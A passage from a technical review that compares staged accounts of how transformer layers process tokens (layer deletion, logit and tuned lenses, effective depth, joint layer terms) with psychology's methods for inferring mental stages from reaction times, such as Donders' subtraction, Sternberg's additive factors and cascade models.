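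| Mix, compress, refine | 20% or earlier; about 85% | At the first boundary, which is abrupt | Yes | Boundaries fixed for each model; attention varies with the prompt |
| Guess, refine | None in general; in the first half for tasks with set answers | Only for tasks with set answers | Weak: mostly one process of revision | No: harder predictions take more layers |
| Conceptualization, reasoning, textualization | Set separately for each model and task | Yes: each layer belongs to one stage | Yes | Same stages, but their lengths depend on the task |
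| Sensory, workspace, motor | About a third; shortly before the output | No: some transitions are gradual | Yes | Same regions, but some words surface earlier |

These accounts would partly agree whatever the models had learned. At the last position of "The keys to the cabinet", the vector starts out representing "cabinet" and has to end up as a prediction of the next word. Any account will therefore have early layers tied to the input, late layers tied to the output, and something else in between.

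The boundaries match only in places. Three of the accounts cover Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers. If the typical percentages hold for it, layer 20 belongs to prediction ensembling in one account, to compression in another, and to the part of the network that chooses among permitted answers in the third. All three descriptions could be true, since attention could be mostly inactive while the MLPs raise the scores of plausible tokens, but the accounts divide the network differently. Lad and colleagues put a boundary around halfway. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also see predictions start to improve there, but don't count it as a boundary because nothing distinctive happens to the marker's vector at that point.

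The descriptions of attention are harder to reconcile. Lad and colleagues report that attention is most local in early layers and becomes less local with depth, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call early attention diffuse and late attention local. Part of the conflict may come from how they measure attention. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the previous sixteen tokens is local by one measure and diffuse by the other, and a late head that attends to its own position may not count as attending to the tokens before it. The accounts also differ on later layers. Shao and colleagues call the layers at about 70 to 90 per cent of the model's depth idle, but prediction neurons are densest there according to the four-stage account.

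Kumar and Srinivasan (2025), in *SHISHULM*, treat the accounts as compatible and use them to design a more efficient model. They reasoned that late layers may not need attention if they only refine a prediction. They trained models with no attention in roughly the last third of the layers, and added some MLPs to make up for the lost parameters. These models performed about as well as standard ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, the new design's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.54, against 10.67 for the standard one. Performance dropped noticeably when they kept fewer than about half of the attention layers. The results show that a model can learn to do without late attention, but late attention may still be useful in models that have it, because a network trained without it can distribute its computation differently from the start.

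A broad division into local, abstract and predictive layers seems easy to produce. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language whose grammar has three levels, with eight symbols at each level. Early in training, the models used only their first few layers and the last few tokens. Later in training, the most abstract grammatical information appeared in the middle layers, and the second half of the network refined the prediction. Because Parley designed the grammar, he knew exactly what structure to look for. But these models only had to predict the last token of each sentence, a much narrower task than a language model's.

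### Whether every token follows the same sequence

A staged account could fail to generalize because some tokens go through the usual steps at different depths, or because they skip a step. There is more evidence that depth varies. Gupta and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the model's eventual answer reached the top ranks of the tuned lens. In answers of several tokens, such as "New York City" for "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the first token typically took many more layers to get there than the rest. The result was similar when they recorded the last layer at which a token entered the top ranks.

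In ordinary text, they found that function words such as "the" and "of" reached the top ranks earlier than nouns, verbs and adjectives. This comparison is less convincing because the lens outputs common words in early layers almost regardless of the text. When the next word happens to be "the", the model therefore appears to have predicted it early. Some of the difference between kinds of word must come from this bias.

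The workspace study found a similar difference on the input side. Country names appeared in the Jacobian lens after a few layers when the input was unambiguous, but not until about layer 38 when the input was an even blend of two countries.

None of this settles whether tokens skip steps. "City" may come early because the model no longer needs to recall the statue's location after writing "New York", or because it recalls the location again but faster. A researcher could test this by patching in information about a different landmark just before the model predicts "City". If the prediction stays the same, the model probably isn't recalling the location at that point. The evidence is clearer for detokenization. A word that is already a single token has no pieces to join, and the head in Pythia 2.8B showed its joining pattern only when a word was split into several tokens. At least part of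 the first stage therefore depends on the input.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that in Pythia 410M, the marker's vector always grows at layer 5, whatever the prompt. This is weaker evidence for a fixed stage boundary than it seems, because each position in these models receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Nothing comes before the marker, so if every prompt starts with the same marker, its vector has to be identical every time. Its growth at layer 5 therefore doesn't show how the model treats the rest of the text. The behavior of the other tokens can vary with the prompt. Across 20,000 web texts, attention to the marker differed between prompts in the middle and late layers, while the early mixing hardly changed.

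## Inferring mental stages from reaction times

Psychologists proposed mental stages long before anyone could follow activity in a working brain, so most of their evidence came from how long people took to respond. Until about 1850, many scholars thought there was nothing to measure. The physiologist Johannes Müller wrote in 1838 that people would probably never measure the speed of a nerve signal, which he believed was comparable to the speed of light. Meyer and colleagues credit Hermann von Helmholtz with changing this view. Around 1850 he found that human nerves conduct signals at only about 50 metres per second, which made it reasonable to ask how long a thought takes.

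### Subtracting one task from another

Donders compared three tasks. Task A has one stimulus and one response, such as pressing a key when a light comes on. Task B has several lights, each with its own key. Task C has several lights but only one key, which people press for one light and leave alone for the others. Donders reasoned that Task C requires people to tell the lights apart, that Task B also requires them to choose a key, and that Task A requires neither.

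In the example of the lights, Crump subtracted the time for a task like A from the time for Task C. Subtracting the time for Task C from the time for Task B gives the time for choosing a key. If Task C takes 170 milliseconds and Task B takes 220, choosing a key takes 50 milliseconds.

The subtraction works only if adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged, an assumption known as pure insertion. This assumption could easily be false here. People know in Task A which finger they will use and can have it ready, but in Task B they don't, so the movement itself may start more slowly. The subtraction would then count that delay as time spent choosing. In Task C, people must also choose whether to press at all, a choice Donders left out.

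Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first official laboratory of experimental psychology, added a Task D, in which people pressed the same key for every stimulus as soon as they thought they had identified it. He claimed to have used the four tasks to measure more than half a dozen kinds of mental process, including association and judgement. But estimates of how long a stage lasted differed substantially between laboratories, depending on participants' experience and how they approached the task. In 1893 Wundt's former student Oswald Külpe published a critique from which the method didn't recover, and research on reaction times declined for about fifty years.

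### Changing the difficulty of one task

*The discovery of processing stages* (1969) introduced Sternberg's additive-factors method, which does not rely on the assumption of pure insertion. Participants do the same task throughout, and the experimenter makes parts of it harder.

Suppose people see a digit and press a key that depends on it. The experimenter can blur the digit, use an awkward arrangement of keys, or do both. The average times are:

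- clear digit, simple keys: 400 ms
- blurred digit, simple keys: 450 ms
- clear digit, awkward keys: 430 ms
- blurred digit, awkward keys: 480 ms

Blurring adds 50 milliseconds with either arrangement of keys, and the awkward keys add 30 with either kind of digit. The interaction contrast is the joint effect of the two changes minus the sum of their separate effects, which comes to

480 − 450 − 430 + 400 = 0

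Two successive stages would explain the zero. Let R be the average time to recognise a clear digit and R′ the time for a blurred one, and let C and C′ be the times to choose a key in the simple and awkward arrangements. If choosing starts when recognition ends, the total time is the sum of the two, and the contrast is

(R′ + C′) − (R′ + C) − (R + C′) + (R + C) = 0

All the terms cancel, however long each stage takes. This holds even if the stages' durations are correlated from trial to trial, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

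Now suppose that people take 510 milliseconds when both changes are present. The contrast becomes 510 − 450 − 430 + 400 = 30, so the two changes together cost 30 milliseconds more than they do separately. Sternberg would infer that they affect at least one stage in common. For example, people might look back at the digit while working out which key to press, so that a blurred digit slows the choice as well. (Researchers can calculate the same contrast for two layers of a transformer by removing them separately and together.)

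Both inferences depend on assumptions that Meyer and colleagues set out. The stages must not overlap, each change must affect the duration of only one stage, and the quality of a stage's result must not depend on how long the stage takes. The last assumption fails if blurring a digit leaves people less certain what they saw. They may then take longer to choose a key, even though blurring directly affects only recognition.

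A zero contrast also does not show which stage comes first, because R + C equals C + R. Since it is a failure to find a difference, its weight as evidence depends on the precision of the experiment. If each of the four averages has an independent standard error of 5 milliseconds, the contrast has a standard error of √(4 × 5²) = 10 milliseconds. An observed zero would then be compatible with a true interaction of nearly 20 milliseconds in either direction.

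Sternberg applied the method to his own memory-search task. He varied the legibility of the test symbol, the length of the memorised list and the probability of each response. Their effects on average reaction time were additive, so he inferred at least three stages: encoding the symbol, searching memory and selecting a response.

In a fuller example, described in Posner's *Timing the Brain* (2005), Stanislas Dehaene (1996) had people judge whether a digit was above or below five. He proposed that they identify the digit, compare it with five, select a response and check for errors. He showed digits as numerals or words ("3" or "three") to affect identification, used digits close to five or far from it (6 or 9) to affect comparison, and had people use their dominant or other hand to affect the response. Each change affected reaction time, and the effects were additive.

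Dehaene also recorded electrical activity from the scalp, and each factor changed it at a different time and in a different place. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the additivity of reaction times. His case for the error-checking stage is weaker because he compared correct trials with incorrect ones. Experimenters can control whether people see "three" or "3", but not when they make a mistake, so the incorrect trials may differ from the correct ones in many other ways.

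### Additive times from overlapping processes

McClelland's cascade model produces nearly additive times without any completed stages. It consists of components in a chain, each with a level of activation. When a stimulus appears, the first component's activation starts to rise, and the component immediately passes on whatever activation it has. Every other component moves towards the level of the one before it, at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

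rate of change of a_i = k_i (a_{i−1} − a_i)

Here a_i is the activation of component i and k_i is its rate. A component with a rate of 20 per second moves 63 per cent of the way to a steady input in 50 milliseconds. The person responds when the last component's activation passes a threshold. Later components are active almost from the start, and earlier ones approach their final level but never quite reach it.

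Suppose there are three components. The slowest has a rate k of 5 per second, and the other two, A and B, have rates of 20 and 25. After a few hundred milliseconds, A and B follow their inputs closely, and the slowest component determines how fast the output rises. If the threshold is a fraction θ of the final level, the response time t is then very close to

t = (1/k) × [ln(k_A / (k_A − k)) + ln(k_B / (k_B − k)) + ln(1 / (1 − θ))]

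The rates of A and B appear in separate terms, so slowing A adds the same amount of time whatever B's rate is. With a threshold at 90 per cent of the final level, an exact calculation gives a response time of 562.6 milliseconds. Halving A's rate raises it to 638.2, halving B's raises it to 618.7, and halving both raises it to 692.6. The separate effects are about 76 and 56 milliseconds, while the interaction contrast is −1.7 milliseconds, which hardly any experiment on people could distinguish from zero.

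The approximation requires A and B to remain faster than the slowest component. When they do, the cascade model is consistent with part of Sternberg's reasoning. McClelland found that factors changing the rates of two different processes should have additive effects, while factors changing the rate of the same process should tend to interact. So a psychologist who finds additive effects can infer two processes under either model, but must assume stages to infer that one finishes before the other starts.

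Other changes to a cascade can mislead the psychologist. A faint stimulus might lower the final level of activation instead of the rate at which activation rises. The output then takes longer to reach the threshold, and a smaller k lengthens that delay because the whole formula is multiplied by 1/k. The two changes therefore interact even though they affect different components.

### The dispute over the Stroop task

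In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed. They are slow when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in green. Tom Stafford and colleagues tested 20 people with five levels of colour saturation and with words that matched the colour, conflicted with it or were unrelated to it. Pale colours and conflicting words each slowed people down, and the two effects were additive.

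Stafford and Gurney (2011), in *Additive Factors Do Not Imply Discrete Processing Stages*, argued that this result is not evidence of stages. They simulated the task with an existing neural network model and a standard model of decision-making, and reported that a system with a single stage could also produce additive effects. In a blog post about the work, *It isn’t simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour*, Stafford writes that he built versions with and without discrete stages, and could make either kind produce additive or non-additive times without changing its basic structure. He accuses psychologists of a logical fallacy in inferring separate stages from additive effects just because separate stages can produce them.

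Sternberg replied in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* that he had never claimed they must. In his view, additivity supports the joint hypothesis that the stages are successive and that each factor affects one of them, just as any successful prediction supports a theory. In this case, saturation would affect a stage where people discriminate the colour, and the word would affect a later stage where they retrieve and say the colour's name.

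He also argued that the simulated effects weren't additive. If they were, the extra time for a conflicting word, compared with an unrelated one, would be the same at every saturation. In the single-stage simulation it was 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 at the five levels, from palest to strongest, in arbitrary units. The extra time for an unrelated word, compared with a matching one, was 2.15, 1.25, 1.04, 1.00 and 1.04. At the palest colour, the first effect was 77 per cent larger than its minimum and the second was more than twice its minimum. If the smallest effect in people were 50 milliseconds, a 77 per cent increase would add 38 milliseconds, which an experiment as precise as Stafford's should detect.

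Sternberg also objected that the single-stage model came close to additivity only when its inputs were "locked", meaning that a pale colour delays recognition of the word as much as recognition of the colour. But how quickly people can read a word probably depends on how much its brightness contrasts with the background, and the experimenters kept that contrast constant. Results were similar in another of Stafford's experiments, where the word was white and the colour appeared in a separate patch, so the patch's saturation could hardly have affected how legible the word was.

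Stafford and Gurney are right that additive reaction times do not prove that there are separate stages, and Sternberg accepts this. But additivity can still favour a stage theory, and how strongly it does so depends on how well the alternatives predict it. A single-stage model that yields additive times under some settings and interactions under others predicts additivity only weakly. So does a stage model if the theorist can decide after seeing the results which stages each factor affects. Sternberg's figures show that this simulation is a poor alternative, though a better single-stage model may exist.

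### Tests that use more than the average

Different models can predict the same average reaction times but different patterns of variation. In 1993 Roberts and Sternberg used these differences to compare a stage model with the cascade model and with a model in which people take one of two pathways on each trial.

Alternative pathways also produce additive averages. Suppose that people take each pathway on half the trials, that blurring the digit slows only one pathway, by 100 milliseconds, and that awkward keys slow only the other, by 60. On average, blurring adds 50 milliseconds and awkward keys add 30, just as they did with two stages. The individual trials differ, however. If nothing else varies, the times in milliseconds are:

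| Condition | Two stages | Two pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 400 | 400 |
| Blurred digit | 450 | 400 or 500 |
| Awkward keys | 430 | 400 or 460 |
| Both changes | 480 | 460 or 500 |

Roberts and Sternberg's summation test adds the times of pairs of trials from different conditions. One set of sums pairs trials that have neither change with trials that have both. The other pairs trials that have only one change with trials that have only the other. With two stages, every sum in both sets is 880. With two pathways, the first set contains 860 and 900, while the second also contains 800 and 960. Real times vary for many other reasons, but if the durations of the stages are independent, the two sets of sums should still have the same distribution.

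Their mixture test pools the times instead of adding them. One pool combines the trials that have neither change with those that have both, and the other combines the trials that have only one change. With two pathways, half the times in each pool are 400, a quarter are 460 and a quarter are 500. With two stages, the first pool contains 400 and 480, and the second contains 430 and 450. So times produced by two stages should pass the summation test and fail the mixture test, and times produced by two pathways should do the reverse.

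Roberts and Sternberg applied these tests to four experiments, in which people detected stimuli, identified them, classified them or did overlapping tasks. The stage model passed the summation test very well, and the mixture test counted against alternative pathways. For the cascade model, they worked out which combinations of statistics it allowed. Even the best-fitting version predicted reaction times that varied more than people's did.

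This is stronger evidence for stages than additive averages alone, because the stage model made a more demanding prediction that proved correct. But it covers only four experiments. The cascade model was McClelland's as developed by F. Gregory Ashby, which makes particular assumptions about what varies from trial to trial. A cascade model with different sources of variation might fit better.

### Reading words aloud

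Most theorists of reading abandoned discrete stages for cascades, and then for models in which activation also flows backwards. The main obstacle to these models is a set of additive effects. In a lexical decision task, people decide whether a string of letters is a word. They respond more slowly if the letters are hard to see and if the word is rare, and experimenters have repeatedly found since 1975 that these two effects are additive.

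David Plaut and James Booth claimed in 2000 that a neural network without stages reproduced this result. Besner, Wartak and Robidoux (2008), in *Constraints on Computational Models of Basic Processes in Reading*, ran the network again over a wider range of conditions. Its effects were additive only when the letters were degraded by a certain amount. At lower levels, degradation slowed common words more than rare ones, a pattern nobody had found in skilled readers. At higher levels, it slowed rare words more. In people, the effects have remained additive even when degrading the letters slowed responses by over 200 milliseconds.

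The pattern for reading aloud is more complicated. Robidoux and Besner (2017), in *Reading Aloud*, discuss a 2008 experiment by Shannon O'Malley and Derek Besner, in which people read the same words either alone or mixed with invented non-words. The average times for the real words, in milliseconds, were:

| List | Clear, common | Clear, rare | Degraded, common | Degraded, rare | Interaction contrast |
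|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 470 | 481 | 576 | 602 | 15 |
| Words and non-words | 506 | 513 | 614 | 624 | 3 |

The effects interacted when the list contained only words and were additive when it also contained non-words. Robidoux and Besner tried to reproduce both results with the dual-route cascaded model, a computer simulation that reads aloud both by looking words up and by converting letters to sounds. The model readily produced the interaction. Switching off feedback, the backward flow of activation between levels, made almost no difference, so feedback wasn't responsible.

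The simulation could also produce nearly additive effects, but only when degrading the letters slowed it only slightly. In people, degradation slowed the reading of common words by 106 milliseconds when there were no non-words and by 108 milliseconds when non-words were included, so a weaker effect of degradation can't explain why the interaction disappeared. Another team made its model rely more on the route that converts letters to sounds, but the model then made many mistakes on irregular words such as "pint" that human readers did not make.

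Robidoux and Besner conclude that people read differently depending on what is on the list. Processing cascades when the list contains only words, but when it also includes non-words, at least one process finishes before it passes on its result, perhaps because this stops people from misreading a degraded non-word as a similar real word.

Their account fits both rows of the table, but it requires a further process that detects the non-words and changes how reading works, and the contrasts it has to explain differ by only 12 milliseconds. It also implies that the same person would read the same word in completed stages on one list and in a cascade on another, so a single diagram of reading could not be correct for both.

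### When serial and parallel systems give the same times

Sternberg made a different inference in his 1966 memory experiment. Reaction times rose in a straight line with the number of symbols held in memory, and he inferred that people search the symbols one at a time. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, argues that a straight line shows only that capacity is limited.

If people compared all the symbols at once, the line would be flat only if every comparison took exactly the same time. Otherwise the total time depends on the slowest comparison, which is likely to take longer when there are more comparisons. Suppose each comparison takes 100 milliseconds on average and its duration follows an exponential distribution, which means that an unfinished comparison is as likely to finish in the next instant as it was at the start. The average total is then 100 milliseconds for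 one symbol, 150 for two, 183 for three and 208 for four. This line rises but becomes less steep, so Sternberg's straight line ruled out parallel models of this kind.

Sternberg's linear result didn't rule out parallel comparisons that share a limited capacity. Suppose the unfinished comparisons split a fixed capacity equally, and that capacity is enough for one comparison to finish every 38 milliseconds on average. With four symbols, each comparison runs at a quarter of full speed, but any of the four may finish next, so the average wait for the first to finish is still 38 milliseconds. The remaining three then share the capacity, and the average wait for the next is again 38 milliseconds. Comparing all n symbols therefore takes 38n milliseconds on average, which is a straight line with a slope in the range that Sternberg observed.

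Townsend showed in the 1970s that serial and parallel systems can match in much greater detail. Take two parallel processes, A and B, whose durations are exponentially distributed with rates a and b. The time until the first one finishes is exponentially distributed with rate a + b, and the probability that A finishes first is a/(a + b). The other process then continues at its own rate.

A serial system can do exactly the same. It chooses at random which process to run first, picking A with probability a/(a + b). Whichever it picks runs at rate a + b. The remaining process then runs at rate b if it is B, or at rate a if it is A. The average total time for either system is

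1/(a + b) + [a/(a + b)] × (1/b) + [b/(a + b)] × (1/a)

With a = 2 and b = 1 per second, this is 0.33 + 0.67 + 0.17 = 1.17 seconds. The two systems have the same average total time, the same distribution of total times, and the same distribution of times at which A and B each finish. Even with a perfect record of when each process finished, a researcher could not tell which system had produced it.

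Changing the speed of one process is more informative. Suppose the experimenter makes A's work harder, so that its rate a falls from 2 to 1. In the parallel system, only A's rate changes. To keep matching it, the serial system would have to lower the rate of its first step from 3 to 2 even on trials when it starts with B, change the probability of starting with A from 2/3 to 1/2, and slow A on trials when A comes second. It is hard to see why a change to A would have all these effects in a truly serial system.

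If each change affects only one process, the interaction contrast can distinguish the systems. Suppose one change halves a from 2 to 1, and another halves b from 1 to 0.5. With both processes running in parallel and both having to finish, the average times are:

- neither change: 1.17 seconds
- A slowed: 1.50 seconds
- B slowed: 2.10 seconds
- both slowed: 2.33 seconds

The contrast is −0.10 seconds, which is negative because some of A's extra time passes while the person is still waiting for B. Townsend reports that all independent parallel processes give negative contrasts when both must finish, and positive ones when the first to finish is enough. An ordinary serial system, in which A and B have their own rates and each change affects only one of them, gives zero.

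Schweickert (1978), in *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, used a technique from project scheduling to extend this reasoning to tasks in which some processes run one after another and others run at the same time. Suppose processes A and B start together and take 200 and 150 milliseconds, and process C starts when both have finished and takes 200. The whole task takes 400. Making B 80 milliseconds longer delays the task by only 30, because B had 50 to spare. Making A 40 longer delays it by 40. The two delays sum to 70, but making both changes together delays the task by only 40, so the contrast is −30. If A and C are lengthened instead, the delays add up, because C follows A. By trying many such pairs, a psychologist can work out part of the schedule, sometimes including the order of the processes.

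In 1990 Townsend complained that many researchers still treated a straight line as proof of serial processing. Some defended this as the simpler assumption. Townsend replied that researchers who describe processing "as if" it were serial soon come to believe that it is. He also doubted that the serial account is always simpler. When practice speeds up a search until the number of items hardly affects it, it is a smaller change for a parallel process to gain capacity than for a serial process to become parallel.

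### Looking for stages in brain recordings

Brain recordings can show events that occur between the stimulus and the response, but averaging the recordings across trials blurs any event whose timing varies, such as a decision that begins 300 milliseconds after the stimulus on one trial and 500 on the next. Newer methods search each trial for brief patterns of activity across the scalp that recur in the same order but at varying times. They then estimate how many patterns there are and when each one occurred.

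*The Discovery of Processing Stages*, a 2016 paper that shares its main title with Sternberg's, applied such a method to electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of people recognising word pairs they had studied, and then to Sternberg's memory task. The extra time people needed for longer lists fell within a late stage of comparison and decision, which fits Sternberg's claim that list length affects memory search rather than the perception of the test symbol. In 2025, Weindel and colleagues used a later method of this type to find their five events in contrast judgements.

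These methods improve on reaction times because a researcher can see which interval an experimental change lengthens, instead of inferring it from the total. They are less useful for deciding whether stages exist. Researchers usually assume that the same events occur in the same order on every trial, then find the number and timing of events that best fit the recordings. The result will therefore be a sequence even if some of the underlying processes overlap. An event also doesn't show that the previous process has ended. If the second event marks the start of weighing the evidence and the third marks the start of preparing a movement, people might still be weighing the evidence while they prepare to move.

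### Distinct processes and completed stages

Some of the best evidence that one process must wait for another comes from people doing two tasks at once. Posner reports that Sigman and Dehaene found people can perceive the stimulus for one task, or carry out its response, while working on the other. But the second decision seems to wait for the first. Suppose the first decision ends at 300 milliseconds, and people have finished perceiving the second stimulus by 150. If the second decision can't start until 300, blurring the second stimulus so that it takes 80 milliseconds longer to perceive shouldn't delay their second response. A cascade within one task doesn't predict this waiting. But if people divided a limited capacity between the two decisions, that could produce much of the same delay, for the reason Townsend gave about searching memory.

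Such alternatives do less to weaken the evidence that mental processes are distinct. Sternberg points out that every model shown to produce additive effects, including the cascade and the alternative pathways, does so because it contains functionally distinct processes and each experimental factor affects only one of them. Stafford and Gurney's single-stage model would be an exception if its effects were additive, but they weren't. So Dehaene's finding that the notation of a digit and its distance from five had additive effects is good evidence that people identify and compare digits by processes that an experimenter can change separately, but weaker evidence that they finish identifying a digit before they start to compare it.

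## Whether transformer layers work separately or jointly

Psychologists can make a mental step harder, but they can't remove it and watch the other steps run. Researchers can delete a transformer layer, swap it with its neighbour, or run it without the layers that normally come before it. Deleting one layer usually doesn't ruin the output, as it should if the layers formed a pipeline in which each one needed what the last one produced.

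### Deleting and swapping layers

Besides swapping neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models, Lad and colleagues deleted each layer of the same eight models, one at a time, without any retraining. The altered models' top predictions still matched the originals' 72 to 95 per cent of the time, and a similar pattern appeared on three standard tests of language ability.

That range can't include the first layer. Deleting or swapping it ruined the predictions in every model, spreading the probability thinly over many tokens. If the first layer extends the embedding, as Lad and colleagues believe, the later layers have almost no usable information about the current token without it.

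Even when 95 per cent of single predictions stay the same, a longer answer may often change. If each token independently had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same, a 20-token answer would come out unchanged only 36 per cent of the time. At 72 per cent, it would do so about once in 700 attempts. This may partly explain why maths is an exception to the general robustness. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out the exception in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, citing a study in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but a larger one on maths.

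These experiments mainly test whether layers are specialised. If most predictions depended on a job done by a single middle layer, deleting that layer would do far more harm than it did. But a stage of ten layers could still be specialised, because the other nine can do most of the stage's job when one is deleted.

### Residual networks as ensembles of short paths

Researchers had already seen this robustness in networks that classify images. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, found that deleting one block of layers from a 110-layer residual network usually made no noticeable difference. Each block in such a network adds to its input, as a transformer's layers do. In VGG, an older design in which each layer's output replaces its input, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

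They explained this by writing out the formula for the whole network. With two blocks, it is

h₂ = h₀ + g₁(h₀) + g₂(h₀ + g₁(h₀))

At each block, information can pass through the block or around it, so a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Veit and colleagues tested a network with 54 blocks. Deleting one block closes half the paths. Deleting ten leaves only one path in 1,024, yet the network still classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. Errors increased smoothly as they deleted or shuffled more blocks. An ensemble, a group of separate models whose answers are averaged, also gets worse gradually as it loses members. Most of the training signal came through fairly short paths, 10 to 34 layers deep.

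*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports the same deletion test on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely increased the prediction error. Lad and colleagues explain their own results in much the same way, suggesting that the residual stream lets training build shallow sub-networks that work in parallel, so the model can tolerate damage to any one of them.

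But the paths are not separate models, because g₂ in the formula above receives the sum of h₀ and g₁(h₀), and its output for that sum may differ from the total of its outputs for each part. For example, let h₀ be 1 and g₁(h₀) be 2, and suppose g₂ squares its input. It produces 9, whereas squaring the parts separately and adding the results gives 5. The other 4 can't be attributed to either path alone. The smooth rise in errors is better evidence for an ensemble than the number of paths is, though the average error over thousands of images can rise smoothly even if the network fails abruptly on each one.

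Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, make a newer case for the ensemble view. If each of n layers makes an estimate with an independent error of variance σ², the average of the estimates has variance σ²/n, so doubling the depth should halve this part of the model's prediction error. They fitted a formula to about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models and estimated that the part of the error that depends on depth ℓ is proportional to

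1/ℓ^α, with α = 1.2 ± 0.3

An ensemble predicts an α of 1, which is within this range. They also measured how far each layer rotates the residual stream vector. In Pythia 410M, the middle layers rotated it by similar small angles for 99.6 per cent of tokens, and the angles were smaller in deeper models. The first and last layers rotated it by nearly 90 degrees whatever the model's depth, which suggests that these layers do something different from the middle ones.

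Similar angles don't show that the middle layers do similar work. One layer could turn the vector towards plural verbs and the next equally far towards the past tense. Liu and colleagues also find that simple inputs rarely stop changing early, which they take as evidence against a hierarchy of increasingly abstract steps. But a network could build abstractions on a fixed schedule, with every token changing all the way through. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no single theory explains everything they found.

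### How much of its depth a model uses

Csordás and colleagues tested more directly whether layers build on one another. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much this changed what each later layer added:

change = ‖g_l − g′_l‖ / ‖g_l‖

Here g_l is what layer l normally adds, g′_l is what it adds when an earlier layer is skipped, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. On grade-school maths problems, skipping a layer in the first half of the network greatly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed what later layers added much less, though it affected the prediction about as much. The layers in the second half therefore seem to do important work mostly independently of one another.

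In another version of the test, the researchers skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the top. The second half therefore seems to refine the prediction for the current token rather than work out intermediate results that later tokens can use. This supports broad specialisation, with one change of function about halfway through the layers.

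They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. This supports staged accounts that give their boundaries as percentages of depth.

A network's "effective depth" is the part of it that does more than refine the prediction. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found that effective depth was a fairly stable proportion of total depth in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Training a model to reason at length didn't increase its effective depth.

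The proportion depends heavily on the measure. For the 32-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, effective depth was 73 per cent of the network when measured to the point where layers start to strengthen what is already in the residual stream instead of erasing it. It was 94 per cent when measured to the point where the logit lens's top five tokens begin to overlap with the final top five. For one small reasoning model, a third measure gave 7 per cent on grade-school maths but 75 and 89 per cent on two other tasks. Hu and colleagues admit that their measures are somewhat unstable.

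Other measures give much lower numbers. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports scores between 1.15 and 2.30 for models with 32 to 64 layers, based on how similar the stream is after different layers. The paper warns against taking this to mean that the models use about two layers. Each layer adds its output to a stream that already contains everything before it, so the stream looks similar from one layer to the next even if the layers do different things.

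Whether models use more layers for harder problems bears on generality. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that they do, either on harder maths problems or on questions that required more reasoning steps, and Hu and colleagues agree. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that they do in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* They gave models short family stories. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model should say that Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". Longer stories had chains of up to ten relationships.

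In several of the larger models, the logit lens showed the right answer a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Activation patching indicated that models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens for longer chains. The evidence was clearer in models that Curth and colleagues had trained further on the task.

The studies may disagree because they measured answers of different lengths. Every answer in the family stories was a single token, whereas the earlier studies averaged over all the tokens of longer answers. Many of those tokens are easy to predict, so averaging could hide extra computation on the few that require reasoning.

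### Isolating what layers do only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure joint computation by running every combination of a few neighbouring layers. With two layers, there are four combinations. Each layer turns its input h into h + g(h), so the results are:

- F(both) = h + g₁(h) + g₂(h + g₁(h))
- F(first only) = h + g₁(h)
- F(second only) = h + g₂(h)
- F(neither) = h

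The joint term U is what remains of the combined result after removing what each layer does alone:

U = F(both) − F(first only) − F(second only) + F(neither)

Subtracting F(first only) from F(both) leaves g₂(h + g₁(h)), which is what the second layer adds when the first has already run. F(second only) − F(neither) is g₂(h), which is what the second layer adds by itself. So

U = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

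In other words, U is the difference that the first layer makes to what the second one adds.

Suppose h is a single number, 1, instead of a vector. The first layer adds 2, and the second adds three times whatever it receives. With both layers, h becomes 3 and then 3 + 9 = 12. The first layer alone gives 3, the second alone gives 4, and with neither layer the result is 1. The joint term is 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6, because the second layer adds 9 after the first has run but only 3 without it. If the second layer always added 5, the four results would be 8, 3, 6 and 1, and the joint term would be zero.

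For three layers, Kim and Lim also remove what each pair does together:

U = F(1,2,3) − F(1,2) − F(1,3) − F(2,3) + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) − F(none)

Here F(1,2) is the result of running only layers 1 and 2, and so on. They measured U for up to six layers, which takes 2⁶ = 64 runs. If the layers were linear, U would be exactly the contribution of the one path that passes through all of them. In an ensemble of short paths, that contribution should be small.

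To compare different layers and stages of training, Kim and Lim divide the length of U by the length of what the last layer actually adds. In the example, this gives 6/9, or 0.67. The ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a share of the layer's work. If the second layer added 3h − 8 instead of 3h, it would add 1 with the first layer in place and −5 without it. U would still be 6, but the ratio would rise to 6/1, or 6.

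### How joint terms change during training

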